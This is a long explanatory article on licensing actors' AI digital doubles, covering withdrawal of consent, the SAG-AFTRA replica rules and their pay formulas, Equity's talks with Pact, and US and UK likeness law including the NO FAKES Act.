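Volpato, who plays football for Australia, registered his double in autumn 2026 with Callandor, a Los Angeles start-up that records athletes' permissions and makes them available to brands. The package covers his face, voice, movement patterns and performance data. A brand checks a proposed campaign against the permissions he has already set, without having to negotiate with his management each time. According to Blake, Callandor acts as a licensing agent and the brand produces the advertisement.

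Blake notes that, in return for this convenience, Volpato gives up some control over individual deals. How much is hard to judge, because Blake's phrase "athlete-approved" campaigns might mean that Volpato sees every advertisement or only that he has approved certain categories. If he approves only categories, their wording has to anticipate customers he hasn't thought of. A permission for "sports brands" could include a bookmaker. This is plausible, since the Australian Football League reportedly had to tell its gambling partner, Sportsbet, to stop using AI images of players without their consent.

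The microdrama licence reported in November is more direct because the company makes the episodes itself, so there may be no registry or agency between whoever has the model and whoever decides how to use it. gen-ai.news describes a signed licensing agreement but doesn't name either party or give the fee, number of episodes or end date, so it's impossible to tell whether this is a narrow licence for one series or something close to a sale.

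The unit of payment matters a great deal because a company that pays a flat fee pays the same for ten episodes as for a thousand, which gives it an incentive to make more. ActID's customers pay by the episode, according to MIA Market, so the income grows with use. Per-episode pay may still not add up to a decent sum. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in 'Selling' Their Faces to AI* (2026) found that users of such services reported few real gains.

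Callandor's model looks better suited to an agency with many clients, because someone other than the customer keeps the record of what each client allows. The microdrama licence is probably closer to what a working actor will see, and that actor may have little else to rely on. Qué!'s *Hollywood ya prefiere actores clonados IA* (2026) says microdrama actors are losing work to their own clones because of a legal gap outside the union.

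### What an actor can take back

An actor can easily withdraw permission before anyone has used it, by leaving a catalogue or changing the permissions in a registry. New customers will then be refused. Withdrawing permission from existing customers is harder. Vargas warns that contracts may offer limited protection once a reusable likeness has left the marketplace, since a platform can take down a listing but can't delete pictures that people have already downloaded.

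Once a producer has generated the scenes, withdrawal becomes expensive for the actor or the producer. A contract can let the actor withdraw at this stage by repaying the fee, or only if the producer has broken the terms. If it gives no right to withdraw, the actor will probably have to show a breach. Changing their mind is unlikely to be enough when the producer has spent money in reliance on the deal.

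After a film's release, an actor can realistically stop new uses of the double but not the film itself. Distributors and broadcasters would not buy a film that one performer could cancel, so film contracts commonly prevent performers from seeking a court order against release and leave them with a claim for money. Even an actor who won in court could not recall the discs and downloads that people already have. A studio could in theory put a different face on the double in the streaming version, using much the same technology that made it. An actor with enough bargaining power might ask for that remedy in serious cases, such as when a studio puts the double in a sex scene that the licence barred.

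Whether an actor can withdraw from a trained model depends on how the developer trained it. A model contains large tables of numbers called weights. In one common method, low-rank adaptation, the developer leaves an existing table *W* alone and trains two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, on pictures of the actor. The model then works with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, these two additional tables contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1 per cent as many. They can be stored in a separate file. Deleting that file restores *W* exactly and removes what the model learned from this actor's scans.

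If the developer trained the model's own weights, *W*, on the actor's scans along with millions of other pictures, no separate file holds the actor's likeness, because each picture changed many of the same weights. The developer can go back to a version from before the scans and train again without them, which may be very expensive. It can try "machine unlearning", methods for reducing what a model retains of particular data, though it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. It can also block requests for the actor by name, but the model keeps the learned likeness and people may look for ways around the block.

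A general video model may have learned a famous actor's face from films and publicity pictures before the licence existed, and deleting the separate file won't change that. The actor can still insist on deletion, since the file probably makes a much better double than the general model does alone. A licence can also require the customer to sign a statement that it has deleted everything, and give the actor the right to send someone to inspect the customer's systems, but an inspector is unlikely to find a copy that a subcontractor has kept on a drive at home.

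## How union contracts treat a licensed double

In American film and television, the minimum terms for a licensed double come from SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the AMPTP. The two sides wrote their first detailed rules on digital replicas in 2023, to end that year's strike, and revised them in 2026. Both versions distinguish between a replica a producer makes for a job and one that already exists, and an actor's minimum pay depends heavily on which kind is used.

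### The 2023 rules

An employment-based digital replica is one that a producer makes in connection with a performer's work on a particular film or series, typically by scanning them on set. An independently created digital replica comes from outside the production that uses it, and the performer does no other work on that production. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, explains that a replica made for one film remains employment-based even if another production uses it later.

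The producer owns an employment-based replica, much as it owns the footage. The performer has a right to refuse new uses and usually a right to be paid for them. So an actor scanned on set can stop the studio from using the replica in another film, but has no right to take the files and license them to a competitor.

A producer that wants to scan a performer must give 48 hours' notice, or notice at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The performer must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract. Scanning counts as work. On a day with no other work, it normally earns a full day's pay, or half a day's pay for a four-hour session that the producer scheduled around the performer's other commitments. A performer can refuse, but the producer can then hire someone else, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*. This considerably weakens the right to refuse for an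 unknown actor who needs the part.

Consent to the scan does not cover use of the replica. The producer needs further consent to use it in footage or sound that the performer never recorded, unless the result stays substantially true to the original script and performance. The producer also needs no further consent for stunts that no human could do without serious risk, or for characters nobody could recognise, such as someone in a mask.

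Each consent must include "a reasonably specific description of the intended use". SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum that contains the full rules, does not define the phrase. The union told members that an arbitrator would take it to mean a specific description, and pointed to legal precedent on the word "reasonably", but not to any ruling about replicas. An arbitrator would almost certainly accept "Your character crosses the burning bridge in scene 42, without dialogue" and reject "any use the producer considers necessary", but "additional action scenes" is harder to predict. For a television series, the producer must identify each episode and describe the use in it.

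A new project needs new consent, and so does a different use in the same project. The producer can't get consent for other films when it first hires the performer, except for planned groups such as trilogies. Even then, it has to name each film and describe each use, and the consent is valid only if the performer also works on the later film or has died before production starts. Consent remains valid after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the performer died without consenting, the producer must ask whoever controls the performer's rights, or the union if it can't find that person.

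For a replica in the film it was made for, the pay formula is

replica pay = days replaced × the performer's daily rate or scale, whichever is higher

The producer must estimate in good faith, using objective criteria, how many days the performer would have needed to play the scenes in person. The performer also gets residuals, the further payments actors receive when a film is shown in new markets, if the same work in person would have earned them.

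A producer owes nothing extra for using a replica if the performer's existing fee would have covered the additional days, or if the replica is used to adjust a scene the performer played in person. The contract gives the example of moving someone from the front seat of a car to the back. Performers under Schedule F, who earn large flat fees for a whole film, get no additional pay under the formula, so many stars have to negotiate any payment for a double themselves.

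If the producer wants to use the replica in a different film, it has to bargain again and pay at least the day performer rate. If the new use is in a medium with its own SAG-AFTRA contract, that contract's minimum applies instead.

Extras have a weaker pay rule. The payment for the day of the scan also covers use of the replica in the same film, but the producer can't use the replica to avoid hiring the extra or to meet the required number of human extras. Use in another film requires new consent and at least a day's pay at the union minimum, currently $231. This addresses the extras' main fear from 2023, but the minimum is modest for a replica that might appear in crowd scenes over weeks of shooting.

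The 2023 terms for independently created replicas were weaker. A producer needed specific written consent and had to bargain over the fee, which carried pension and health contributions. But SAG-AFTRA told members that there was no minimum fee, so they could decide what to accept. The terms also made an exception for uses that the First Amendment protects, including satire, docudrama and biography. Employment-based replicas have no equivalent exception.

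The union can take a violation of any of these rules to arbitration. The 2023 text limits the remedy to money, so an arbitrator can compensate an actor for an unauthorised scene but can't order the studio to remove it.

### What the 2026 agreement changed

SAG-AFTRA announced on 4 June 2026 that members had ratified a new agreement, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* (2026) gives the vote as 91.42 per cent in favour on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, so about 18 per cent of eligible members voted yes. The studios had proposed the four-year term instead of the usual three, according to the union's magazine (SAG-AFTRA, *Summer 2026*, 2026). RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) calls the longer term a catch, because the union can't strike over AI until 2030, and AI may change a great deal by then.

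The new deal keeps both kinds of replica from the 2023 rules, and the Association of Talent Agents' summary lists no change to the formula that counts shooting days. The most important addition for licensing is a minimum price for independently created replicas. A producer must now pay at least the day performer rate, plus residuals if a human performer would have earned them for the same performance.

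The agreement also closes some gaps in the rules for replicas made on a job. It treats "no scan" replicas as employment-based, and it limits the exemption for work that stays "as scripted" to a script the performer had received by the last day they performed the scene. Without that limit, a producer might write new material afterwards and argue that the replica was following the script.

Dubbing is a bigger reversal. In 2023 the studios kept the right to use a replica to put a performance into another language without asking. They will need consent for films that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A film that starts before then stays under the old rule, so an actor who cares about this still needs a term on languages in their own contract. (The 2023 exception covered employment-based replicas and altered footage. It did not mention independently created ones, so a studio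 that licensed one probably needed consent for dubbing already.)

The new agreement also bars studios from using replicas during a strike wherever the use needs consent and the performer could have refused to work. SAG-AFTRA had previously told members that if they consented before a strike, the producer could continue to use the replica within the limits of that consent. A studio with enough advance consents could therefore have kept some productions going during the strike. The change will probably matter most in the summer of 2030, when the contract expires.

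The additions also require producers to let only people with a legitimate business need access the files, and to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for the union's protections unless the buyer accepts them in writing and SAG-AFTRA approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond. A producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but doesn't have to volunteer it.

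Performers get much less protection when their work is used to train AI. If a studio is paid to license performances to an outside company for training a generative AI system sold to the public, the studio must notify the union in writing and discuss the licence if asked. This clause gives performers no veto and doesn't guarantee them a share of the money. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, from the law firm Jackson Lewis, expects the unions to keep pressing studios about training.

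### Synthetic performers

The 2023 contract required a producer to notify SAG-AFTRA and offer to bargain before giving a human role to a synthetic performer. In 2026 the union was expected to ask for a payment equal to what a member would have earned in the role, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a non-starter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

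The union got a different test, under which studios say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer has to show this value over both a digital replica and a human performer. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, long enough to disrupt a shooting schedule.

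Nobody has defined "significant additional value", so the first arbitrator to hear a case will have a lot of freedom to interpret it. But the comparison with replicas gives studios a reason to license doubles, because a producer who wants a character to fall off a building will have to explain why they can't use a union member's double. The union also prefers a member's double to a character with no member behind it.

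### A double that an agency has scanned

Suppose an agency scans an actor with no film in mind. Two years later, a studio licenses the double for a film on which the actor does no work. The double is an independently created replica. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 bulletin describes this situation, noting that such a replica "might be one that a performer owns and is licensing to the producer". The Association of Talent Agents also uses the example of a replica that the performer made beforehand.

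The contract applies the rule on independently created replicas to films "for which the natural performer was not employed", so whether it applies depends on the actor's connection with the film. The union guide *Digital Replicas 101* seems to conflict with this. It describes an independently created replica as one made without the performer's participation, and an actor who spends three hours in a scanning booth has clearly participated. The later documents fit the contract's wording better than the guide does.

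The studio therefore owes at least the day performer rate, plus any residuals that apply. It also owes pension and health contributions, because the 2023 text requires them on any compensation the performer receives for the use of an independently created replica, and the 2026 summary describes them as an existing requirement. These contributions could help an actor who has stopped working in person, since eligibility for the union's health plan depends partly on covered earnings.

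The actor also has to sign a consent that describes the intended use, which is awkward for any rental scheme that relies on standing permissions. An agency can screen offers if it knows that a client accepts science fiction but not nudity, but a studio bound by the SAG-AFTRA contract would still need the client's signature for the particular film. The timing is slightly looser than for replicas from another job, because the contract requires consent before "exploitation" rather than before "use". A studio with lawful access to the scans might argue that it can generate a few tests first.

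The category is less clear if the actor also works on the film. Suppose the studio hires the actor for two days and its effects team builds a double from the agency's scans to avoid another scanning session. The scans existed before the job, but the team built the double for a film on which the actor is an employee. The double is probably employment-based, particularly now that a replica no longer needs a new scan to qualify. The studio would then owe the actor pay for each day of work the double replaces. The studio might also claim to own the double, so the licence for the scans should settle ownership in advance.

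An agency could also scan a client at a studio's request after the client has accepted a part. The scan still looks employment-based, even though the agency made it, because it is connected with a job on a particular film.

The First Amendment exception is a weakness of the agency-made double. Under the union contract, a studio making a biographical film about a famous actor may not need the actor's consent. The exception does not entitle the studio to the agency's files, but the studio could build its own replica from old footage. State law may still restrict what it can do.

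SAG-AFTRA is not known to have responded to the agency arrangement reported on 9 November. Three days later, Montañez Romero (2026) reported in *La IA divide a Hollywood* that the union says replicating an actor's image or voice with AI requires consent. SAG-AFTRA has taken that position for years, so the article is weak evidence that it was replying to the agency. The union would have little obvious reason to object to a scheme in which actors own their doubles and approve each use, but more reason to worry if the customers were not covered by its contracts.

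### A worked example

The day performer rate is $1,283 from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027, according to the AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). Take an actor who works for one day at that rate. The producer then uses an employment-based double for scenes that would have needed the actor for another four days. The double earns

4 × $1,283 = $5,132

and the actor receives $6,415 in total, before commission and tax. If the actor had negotiated $3,000 a day, the four days would be worth $12,000.

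The producer also pays pension and health contributions. If the rate were 20 per cent, a round figure rather than the actual rate, they would add $1,026 for the four replaced days. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the 2026 deal increases studio contributions to the pension and health plans.

It may be cheaper to hire the actor for the whole week:

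| How the producer fills five shooting days | Minimum pay to the actor |
|---|---:|
| Actor in person, on a weekly contract | $4,456 |
| Actor in person, at the daily rate | $6,415 |
| One day in person and four by an employment-based double | $6,415 |
| Agency-made double for all five days | $1,283 |

At scale, the employment-based double costs $1,959 more in wages than a weekly contract. The producer may still save money on sets, travel and crew. It also avoids some wages because the formula excludes overtime and the days between two pieces of work, for which a producer sometimes has to pay when the actor works in person. An actor needed on Monday and Friday might earn five days' pay in person but would earn two days' pay for the use of a double.

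The estimate could be hard to check. If a model generates the whole scene, there is no shooting schedule to compare it with, and a producer can plausibly claim three days when the actor's agent claims four. At the union minimum rate, the difference is $1,283, which may be too little to fight over.

The last row of the table assumes that one day's pay covers the entire use. The Association of Talent Agents calls the day performer rate "the minimum payment for use" of an independently created replica, and does not mention counting days. If that is how the clause works, a studio could replace five days' work with an agency-made double for a fifth of what it would owe if it paid the rate for each day. This makes no difference to a star whose agent can ask for a hundred times as much. An actor who usually works at scale would do better to ask for a daily rate in the licence than to rely on the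 union minimum.

Still, $1,283 is an improvement on the 2023 contract, under which the minimum was nothing.

### Advertisers

SAG-AFTRA has separate contracts for commercials, and their replica terms are in some ways better. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for making a replica and using it to generate performances without the performer present. The union reached this deal without a strike.

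Actors in commercials receive a session fee for making the advertisement, use fees for showing it, and holding fees for keeping it available for later. An advertiser that generates a performance with a replica owes the actor one and a half session fees plus the full use and holding fees, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Member Message Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information*. If the session fee were $800, the actor would be owed $1,200 before any use fees. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the advertiser can credit one session fee towards the use fees, so the premium may be smaller than it appears.

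This formula suits an agency-made double well. It pays for continued use of the finished advertisement, so a popular campaign earns the actor more without another day of filming. The union calls its definition of a replica broad, and that definition probably covers a double the actor already owns. Consent again requires a reasonably specific description of the use. The law firm Davis+Gilbert explains that an advertiser can get this consent through a standard Digital Replica Rider attached to the employment contract or in a separate document.

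Advertisers also accepted something close to the payment the film studios refused. If a synthetic performer appears in a commercial alongside at least one human in a principal on-camera role, the producer owes one and a half session fees, with pension and health contributions, within 30 days of the first broadcast. The producer also owes any use and holding fees that a human would have earned. An advertiser therefore saves little by using a synthetic performer instead of a human.

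### Game companies

SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new Interactive Media Agreement, the union's contract for video games, in July 2025. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, regards the handling of AI as the agreement's notable change. Games need a different approach to pay because a character may speak thousands of lines that no actor has recorded, and there may be no shooting days to count.

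SAG-AFTRA uses the same two categories for video games as for film. *A.I. for Interactive*, a union bulletin from before the new agreement, classifies a replica first made for a particular game as employment-based. An actor who brings a ready-made double to a game company would be licensing an independently created replica.

But some actors may not qualify. A May 2025 union proposal, published in SAG-AFTRA's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025), defined an independently created replica as one that can generate new performances of a specific principal performer who has worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract within a certain period. The final wording may differ. A limit like this could leave a retired star's double outside the union's rules, even though a retired star might well want to license one.

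The film minimum does not necessarily apply to a game. Under the 2023 film contract, an employment-based replica used in a new medium is covered by the minimums in that medium's contract, and an agency-made double has no film job behind it. The agent has to start with the game agreement and then add limits on the interactive character's behaviour.

### Non-union AI studios

A company that has signed no SAG-AFTRA agreement owes no scale pay or union contributions, and the union can't take it to arbitration. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in its FAQs that it cannot control companies with which it has no bargaining relationship. The actor would have to rely on the licence and the law. SAG-AFTRA also generally bars members from working for producers without a union contract, but it is less obvious whether licensing a double counts as working.

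A film studio is still bound by its union obligations when it hires a non-union AI company to do the effects. The 2023 rules on altered performances apply when the producer makes the changes "directly or through a third party", and the producer needs consent to use a replica. The position changes if the AI company is itself the film's producer.

Microdramas are partly in this gap even when a major studio makes them. The 2026 summary places them under the union's terms for new media, which leave rates open to negotiation and omit many of the usual conditions. If an AMPTP company starts making microdramas on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for performers to consider in their own negotiations. A start-up outside the AMPTP wouldn't have to join the talks.

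An agent could ask a non-union customer to match the union terms by contract, including daily pay and a contribution towards the actor's health insurance. A star might get these terms, but an actor with several similar-looking competitors in the same catalogue probably would not.

### Equity and Pact in the UK

Equity, the British performers' union, has been negotiating many of the same issues with Pact, the trade body for UK producers. In an earlier ballot, 99 per cent of those voting said they were prepared to refuse scanning on set to secure AI protections. Televisual's *Equity vote yes on possible AI strike* puts the turnout at 75 per cent of 7,746 eligible performers, all of whom had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021. The ballot was only indicative, so it did not legally protect anyone who refused scanning.

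The resulting offer limits each consent to a single project, which is close to what SAG-AFTRA obtained in 2023. According to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*, Equity calls the AI terms the first collective protections of their kind in UK film and television.

Equity also negotiated higher minimum fees over three years. For films with budgets above £50 million, the increase is 24.1 per cent in total, including 17 per cent in the first year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Creamer puts the television increase at 9 per cent. The offer also shortens how long the first fee covers use, so performers should receive secondary payments sooner.

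These increases apply to ordinary minimum fees, and neither account gives a rate for using a digital replica. It is also unclear how the agreement would treat a double that an actor's agency made before the job. Consent for one project would help in either case, but a British actor may have to negotiate the replica fee without a formula like SAG-AFTRA's.

Equity recommended that members accept the offer. Almost 8,000 could vote in the ballot, which closed at noon on 30 November 2026. A brief search found no report of the result, so it is not yet clear whether the new terms will take effect.

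## Which laws stand behind the licence

A producer who can use a famous face for free has little reason to pay for it. A licence can still bring better scans and the actor's help with publicity, and studios that have signed SAG-AFTRA's contract must follow the union's consent rules. But a non-union start-up with plenty of old footage may not care about any of this, so the price it will pay depends largely on what could happen if it goes ahead without permission.

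Suppose the start-up sees a 10 per cent chance that the actor will sue and win, and expects that losing would cost $400,000 in damages, legal fees and withdrawn episodes. The expected cost of doing without a licence is

0.1 × $400,000 = $40,000

so a licence at $100,000 looks like a bad buy. If a clearer law tripled the actor's chance of winning, the expected cost would be $120,000 and the same licence would be worth having. A stronger law can therefore raise the price of a double even if nobody ever goes to court.

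### The right of publicity

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. Most US states recognise it in some form, but there is no federal version. California's Civil Code prohibits knowingly using someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent, and sets minimum damages of $750. A famous person can claim much more by proving their actual loss.

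The right is strongest against advertisers. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When Midler's agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the California statute did not cover the imitation, because the voice was not Midler's own. But it held that the state's judge-made law did. A jury later awarded her $400,000. An AI voice clone is not a recording of the actor either, so this case may be more useful to an actor than the statute.

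Actors' rights over their likenesses are harder to enforce against films because the First Amendment protects films as expression. In 2018, Olivia de Havilland lost a case over *Feud*, a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. A California appeals court held that the makers did not need her permission.

The band No Doubt had more success in 2011. It had licensed its members' likenesses to Activision for the video game *Band Hero*, then learned that players could unlock the figures and make them sing other artists' songs. Another California appeals court let the band's claim go ahead because the game showed realistic copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous. A digital double in a film is closer to those figures than to Zeta-Jones playing a part. But neither case involved AI, and a court could reasonably treat a film differently from a game.

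Protection also varies by state, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, which notes that some people are trying federal trademark law instead. A trademark might protect a catchphrase or a particular image used to sell goods, but it is a poor fit for an actor's face, which is used differently in every film.

### State laws written for replicas

California's AB 2602 protects people who sign bad contracts, but it doesn't help actors who are copied without a contract. Public.law's *Labor Code section 927* reproduces the law, which applies to new performances by a replica recorded on or after 1 January 2025, so it can affect a clause in a much older contract.

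A replica clause is unenforceable only if three conditions all hold, as Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* explains. The clause must allow a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. It must lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The person must also have had neither a lawyer nor a union of the right kind.

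Both sides can dispute some of the details. According to Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers*, a vague clause can still be enforceable if the uses fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. A lawyer counts as representation only if they negotiated the replica rights and a signed document states the commercial terms "clearly and conspicuously". A union counts only if its agreement expressly addresses replicas.

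An actor represented only by an agent could still use AB 2602 to escape a vague clause in the licence, so customers have a good reason to insist that the actor hire a lawyer. The law mainly helps people who sign alone, such as extras on non-union productions, and does almost nothing for a star with a careful lawyer.

AB 2602 may not protect some actors who license their digital doubles. It covers contracts for "personal or professional services", and an actor who licenses a face to a microdrama company without doing any work for it may not be providing a service. The law also requires that the double replace work the actor would "otherwise have performed" in person, and it is debatable whether a 60-year-old would have performed as a 20-year-old.

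New York's contract rule, in force since January 2025, has the same three conditions. An actor who signs alone therefore has much the same protection in either state, though the two laws define a replica differently.

California's companion law, AB 1836, covers deceased performers. The state already let heirs control the use of a dead star in advertising and merchandise for 70 years after death, but it broadly exempted films. AB 1836 requires consent to use a digital replica of a dead performer's voice or likeness in a film, television programme or sound recording, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. Its exceptions include news, satire, documentaries and biographical works.

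The heirs of a dead California actor have a statute that specifically covers an unauthorised double in a new film. A living actor has to rely on the general right of publicity, and needs a court to follow the *Band Hero* decision rather than the *Feud* decision.

Tennessee went further in protecting living people. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's name, image and voice, including simulations of the voice. Anyone who knowingly distributes an unauthorised likeness or voice is liable, and so is anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. An actor could therefore sue the maker of a dedicated cloning app as well as its customers. The maker of a general video model would probably not be liable, since copying one individual is not the model's main purpose.

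In September 2026 California added a law, backed by SAG-AFTRA, that requires advertisements shown in the state to explicitly disclose any AI-generated "synthetic performers", according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. New York enacted a similar requirement in December 2025, and its definition excludes characters recognisable as a real performer. If California's definition does the same, advertisers will have to label an invented character but not a licensed double. That would give doubles a small commercial advantage, but viewers might also want to know that a famous actor did not perform in the advertisement.

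### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right to control digital replicas. Senator Chris Coons introduced the current Senate bill in May 2026, with Senator Marsha Blackburn among its co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Updated NO FAKES Act proposed by Salazar, Blackburn* lists the House companion bill as H.R. 8915 and reports that both measures were first introduced in April 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the Senate bill's entire text when it approved the bill in June, and the replacement is the current version.

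Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), every individual would have the right to authorise uses of a digital replica of their voice or visual likeness. The right would be property that a living person could license but not sell or lose in bankruptcy. An actor therefore could not permanently sign away their own double, although an exclusive licence for every use could have nearly the same effect while it lasted.

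A licence from a living adult would be valid for at most ten years. It would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor's own signature. The version introduced in May had let an authorised representative sign. The change matters to agencies because a general authority to act for a client would not be enough for an agent to license the client's double. A child's licence would last at most five years, end when the child turned 18 and require court approval.

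None of these limits applies to a licence under a union agreement that addresses replicas. A double licensed to a studio under SAG-AFTRA's film contract would follow the union's rules, while one licensed to a non-union microdrama company would face the ten-year limit. A customer could keep showing finished work after the licence expired, as long as it followed the licence's terms.

The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, by showing recent authorised public use and filing a notice. Under the committee's text, an old film that is still commercially available counts as such use if the person is readily identifiable in it. Almost any film star would meet that test while a streaming service still carried one of their films, so their heirs could in practice keep the right for the full 70 years.

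Under the bill, an actor could sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public. The minimum damages would be $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 per work for a company other than an online service. The actor would get their losses plus the company's profits from the replica if that total was higher. A star who normally charges $1 million would presumably claim losses and profits. An unknown actor in a series of 60 microdrama episodes might prefer the minimum, which comes to $1.5 million if each episode is a separate work and $25,000 if the whole series is one work. The bill does not define "work", so a court would have to decide which figure applies.

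After a valid complaint, an online platform must remove the replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Sites built around user uploads must also find and remove later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work.

The bill exempts news, commentary, criticism, satire, parody and fleeting uses. It also exempts documentary and biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. Suppliers of general AI tools are not liable unless they design or market a product for copying specific people without permission. This protection probably helps explain why the coalition supporting the bill included major technology firms as well as Hollywood and the recording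 industry (S&P Global, 2026).

The bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except claims under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, which include the ELVIS Act and AB 1836. The bill would apply only to licences signed after it became law, so an actor who signed a 30-year licence in November 2026 probably could not use the bill's ten-year limit to get out of it.

The committee vote on 18 June was unanimous, but Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz did. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate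 floor* (2026). Cruz said he was happy to work with Blackburn but objected "at least as of now". The bill had not passed when Bryan Lourd wrote in support of it on 21 November. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

### Lourd's case and the free-speech objection

Galindo reports that Lourd, the chief executive of CAA, bases his argument on copyright. Anyone who wants to put a song in a film needs its owner's permission, and that requirement supports a large licensing business. Lourd thinks using someone's face should work in much the same way.

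The comparison with copyright is a good argument for requiring consent in ordinary commercial uses. A soft-drink company can ask permission to use a star's face, as it would for a song. The comparison is weaker for speech about the star. People can discuss a song without reproducing it, and copyright law also allows some copying for criticism and parody, but a satirist who wants to mock a film star in a video may have no good substitute for the star's face.

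CAA has asked for more protection than the NO FAKES Act offers. In its July criticism of Meta, the agency said that nobody should use a person's likeness, voice or creative work, including in AI models, "without clear, documented consent", as Ray reports. The bill would mainly regulate replicas that reach the public and tools built to make unauthorised ones. A developer could train a general model on an actor's films without breaking the bill's rules, though copyright law might be an obstacle.

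A stronger right would bring agencies licence fees, and they could also charge for sending takedown complaints, which the bill would let authorised representatives do. So legislators should probably discount an agency's view of how broad the right needs to be. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* argued that broad licences under an earlier version of the bill could dangerously weaken people's control over their own voices and likenesses, even with a ten-year limit and a required description of uses.

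The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes the bill on free-speech grounds. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argues that it would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, also writing for EFF, calls it another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms of replicas. Cruz raised similar concerns, asking whether the bill might cover satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated images that Donald Trump shares on social media.

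Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and targets online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Supporters can also point to its exceptions and to the minimum $25,000 penalty for false complaints. The bill treats people as having knowingly made a false claim if they complain without considering in good faith whether an exception applies.

The exceptions would probably protect a satirist who got to court, but most disputes would end earlier, when a platform decides whether to leave a video up. The platform has little to lose by removing the video and may owe damages if it wrongly leaves it up. The bill reduces those damages if the platform reasonably believed that the video was not a replica, but not if it reasonably mistook a replica for satire.

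The procedure also favours the person complaining, who can sign electronically, while the person who posted the video needs a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary to object. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the video, which is a long time for a joke about the news, and it doesn't have to restore it at all. Congress could fix much of this without weakening an actor's claim against a producer, for example by accepting electronic signatures from both sides and protecting platforms that make reasonable judgements about satire.

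### The UK

Britain has no general right of publicity. Actors there can sometimes sue for passing off, but they have to show that they have a commercial reputation, that someone misled the public into thinking they had endorsed or approved a product, and that this caused damage. Rihanna won such a case against Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture on it. The courts accepted that shoppers would think she had authorised the shirt, partly because of her earlier association with the shop, but they also said that celebrities have no general right to control their image.

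Passing off gives actors weak protection against a double that is accurately labelled. If a film opens with a notice that the star had nothing to do with it, viewers may not be misled. Under the NO FAKES Act, by contrast, such a disclaimer is no defence. British actors may have other claims, such as under data protection or copyright law, but none was designed to give people control over realistic copies of themselves.

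On 30 November 2026, the day Equity's ballot on its agreement with Pact closed, news outlets reported an open letter asking the government to change this. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* reports that 5,000 Equity members signed it, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and Emma Thompson. The signatories ask the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness that anyone could use to prevent "malicious digital replicas". They also accuse AI companies of stealing artistic works on an industrial scale to train their models.

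The proposed right protects more than the American one, since the NO FAKES Act covers only voice and visual likeness. Mannerisms are particularly difficult to protect because impressionists copy them for a living. The proposal may be narrower in another way, if it prohibits only malicious replicas. Such a law might do little for the licensing market, because a producer who uses an actor's double to save money isn't obviously malicious. The government would have to settle both points when drafting a bill.

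### A star who refuses a licence

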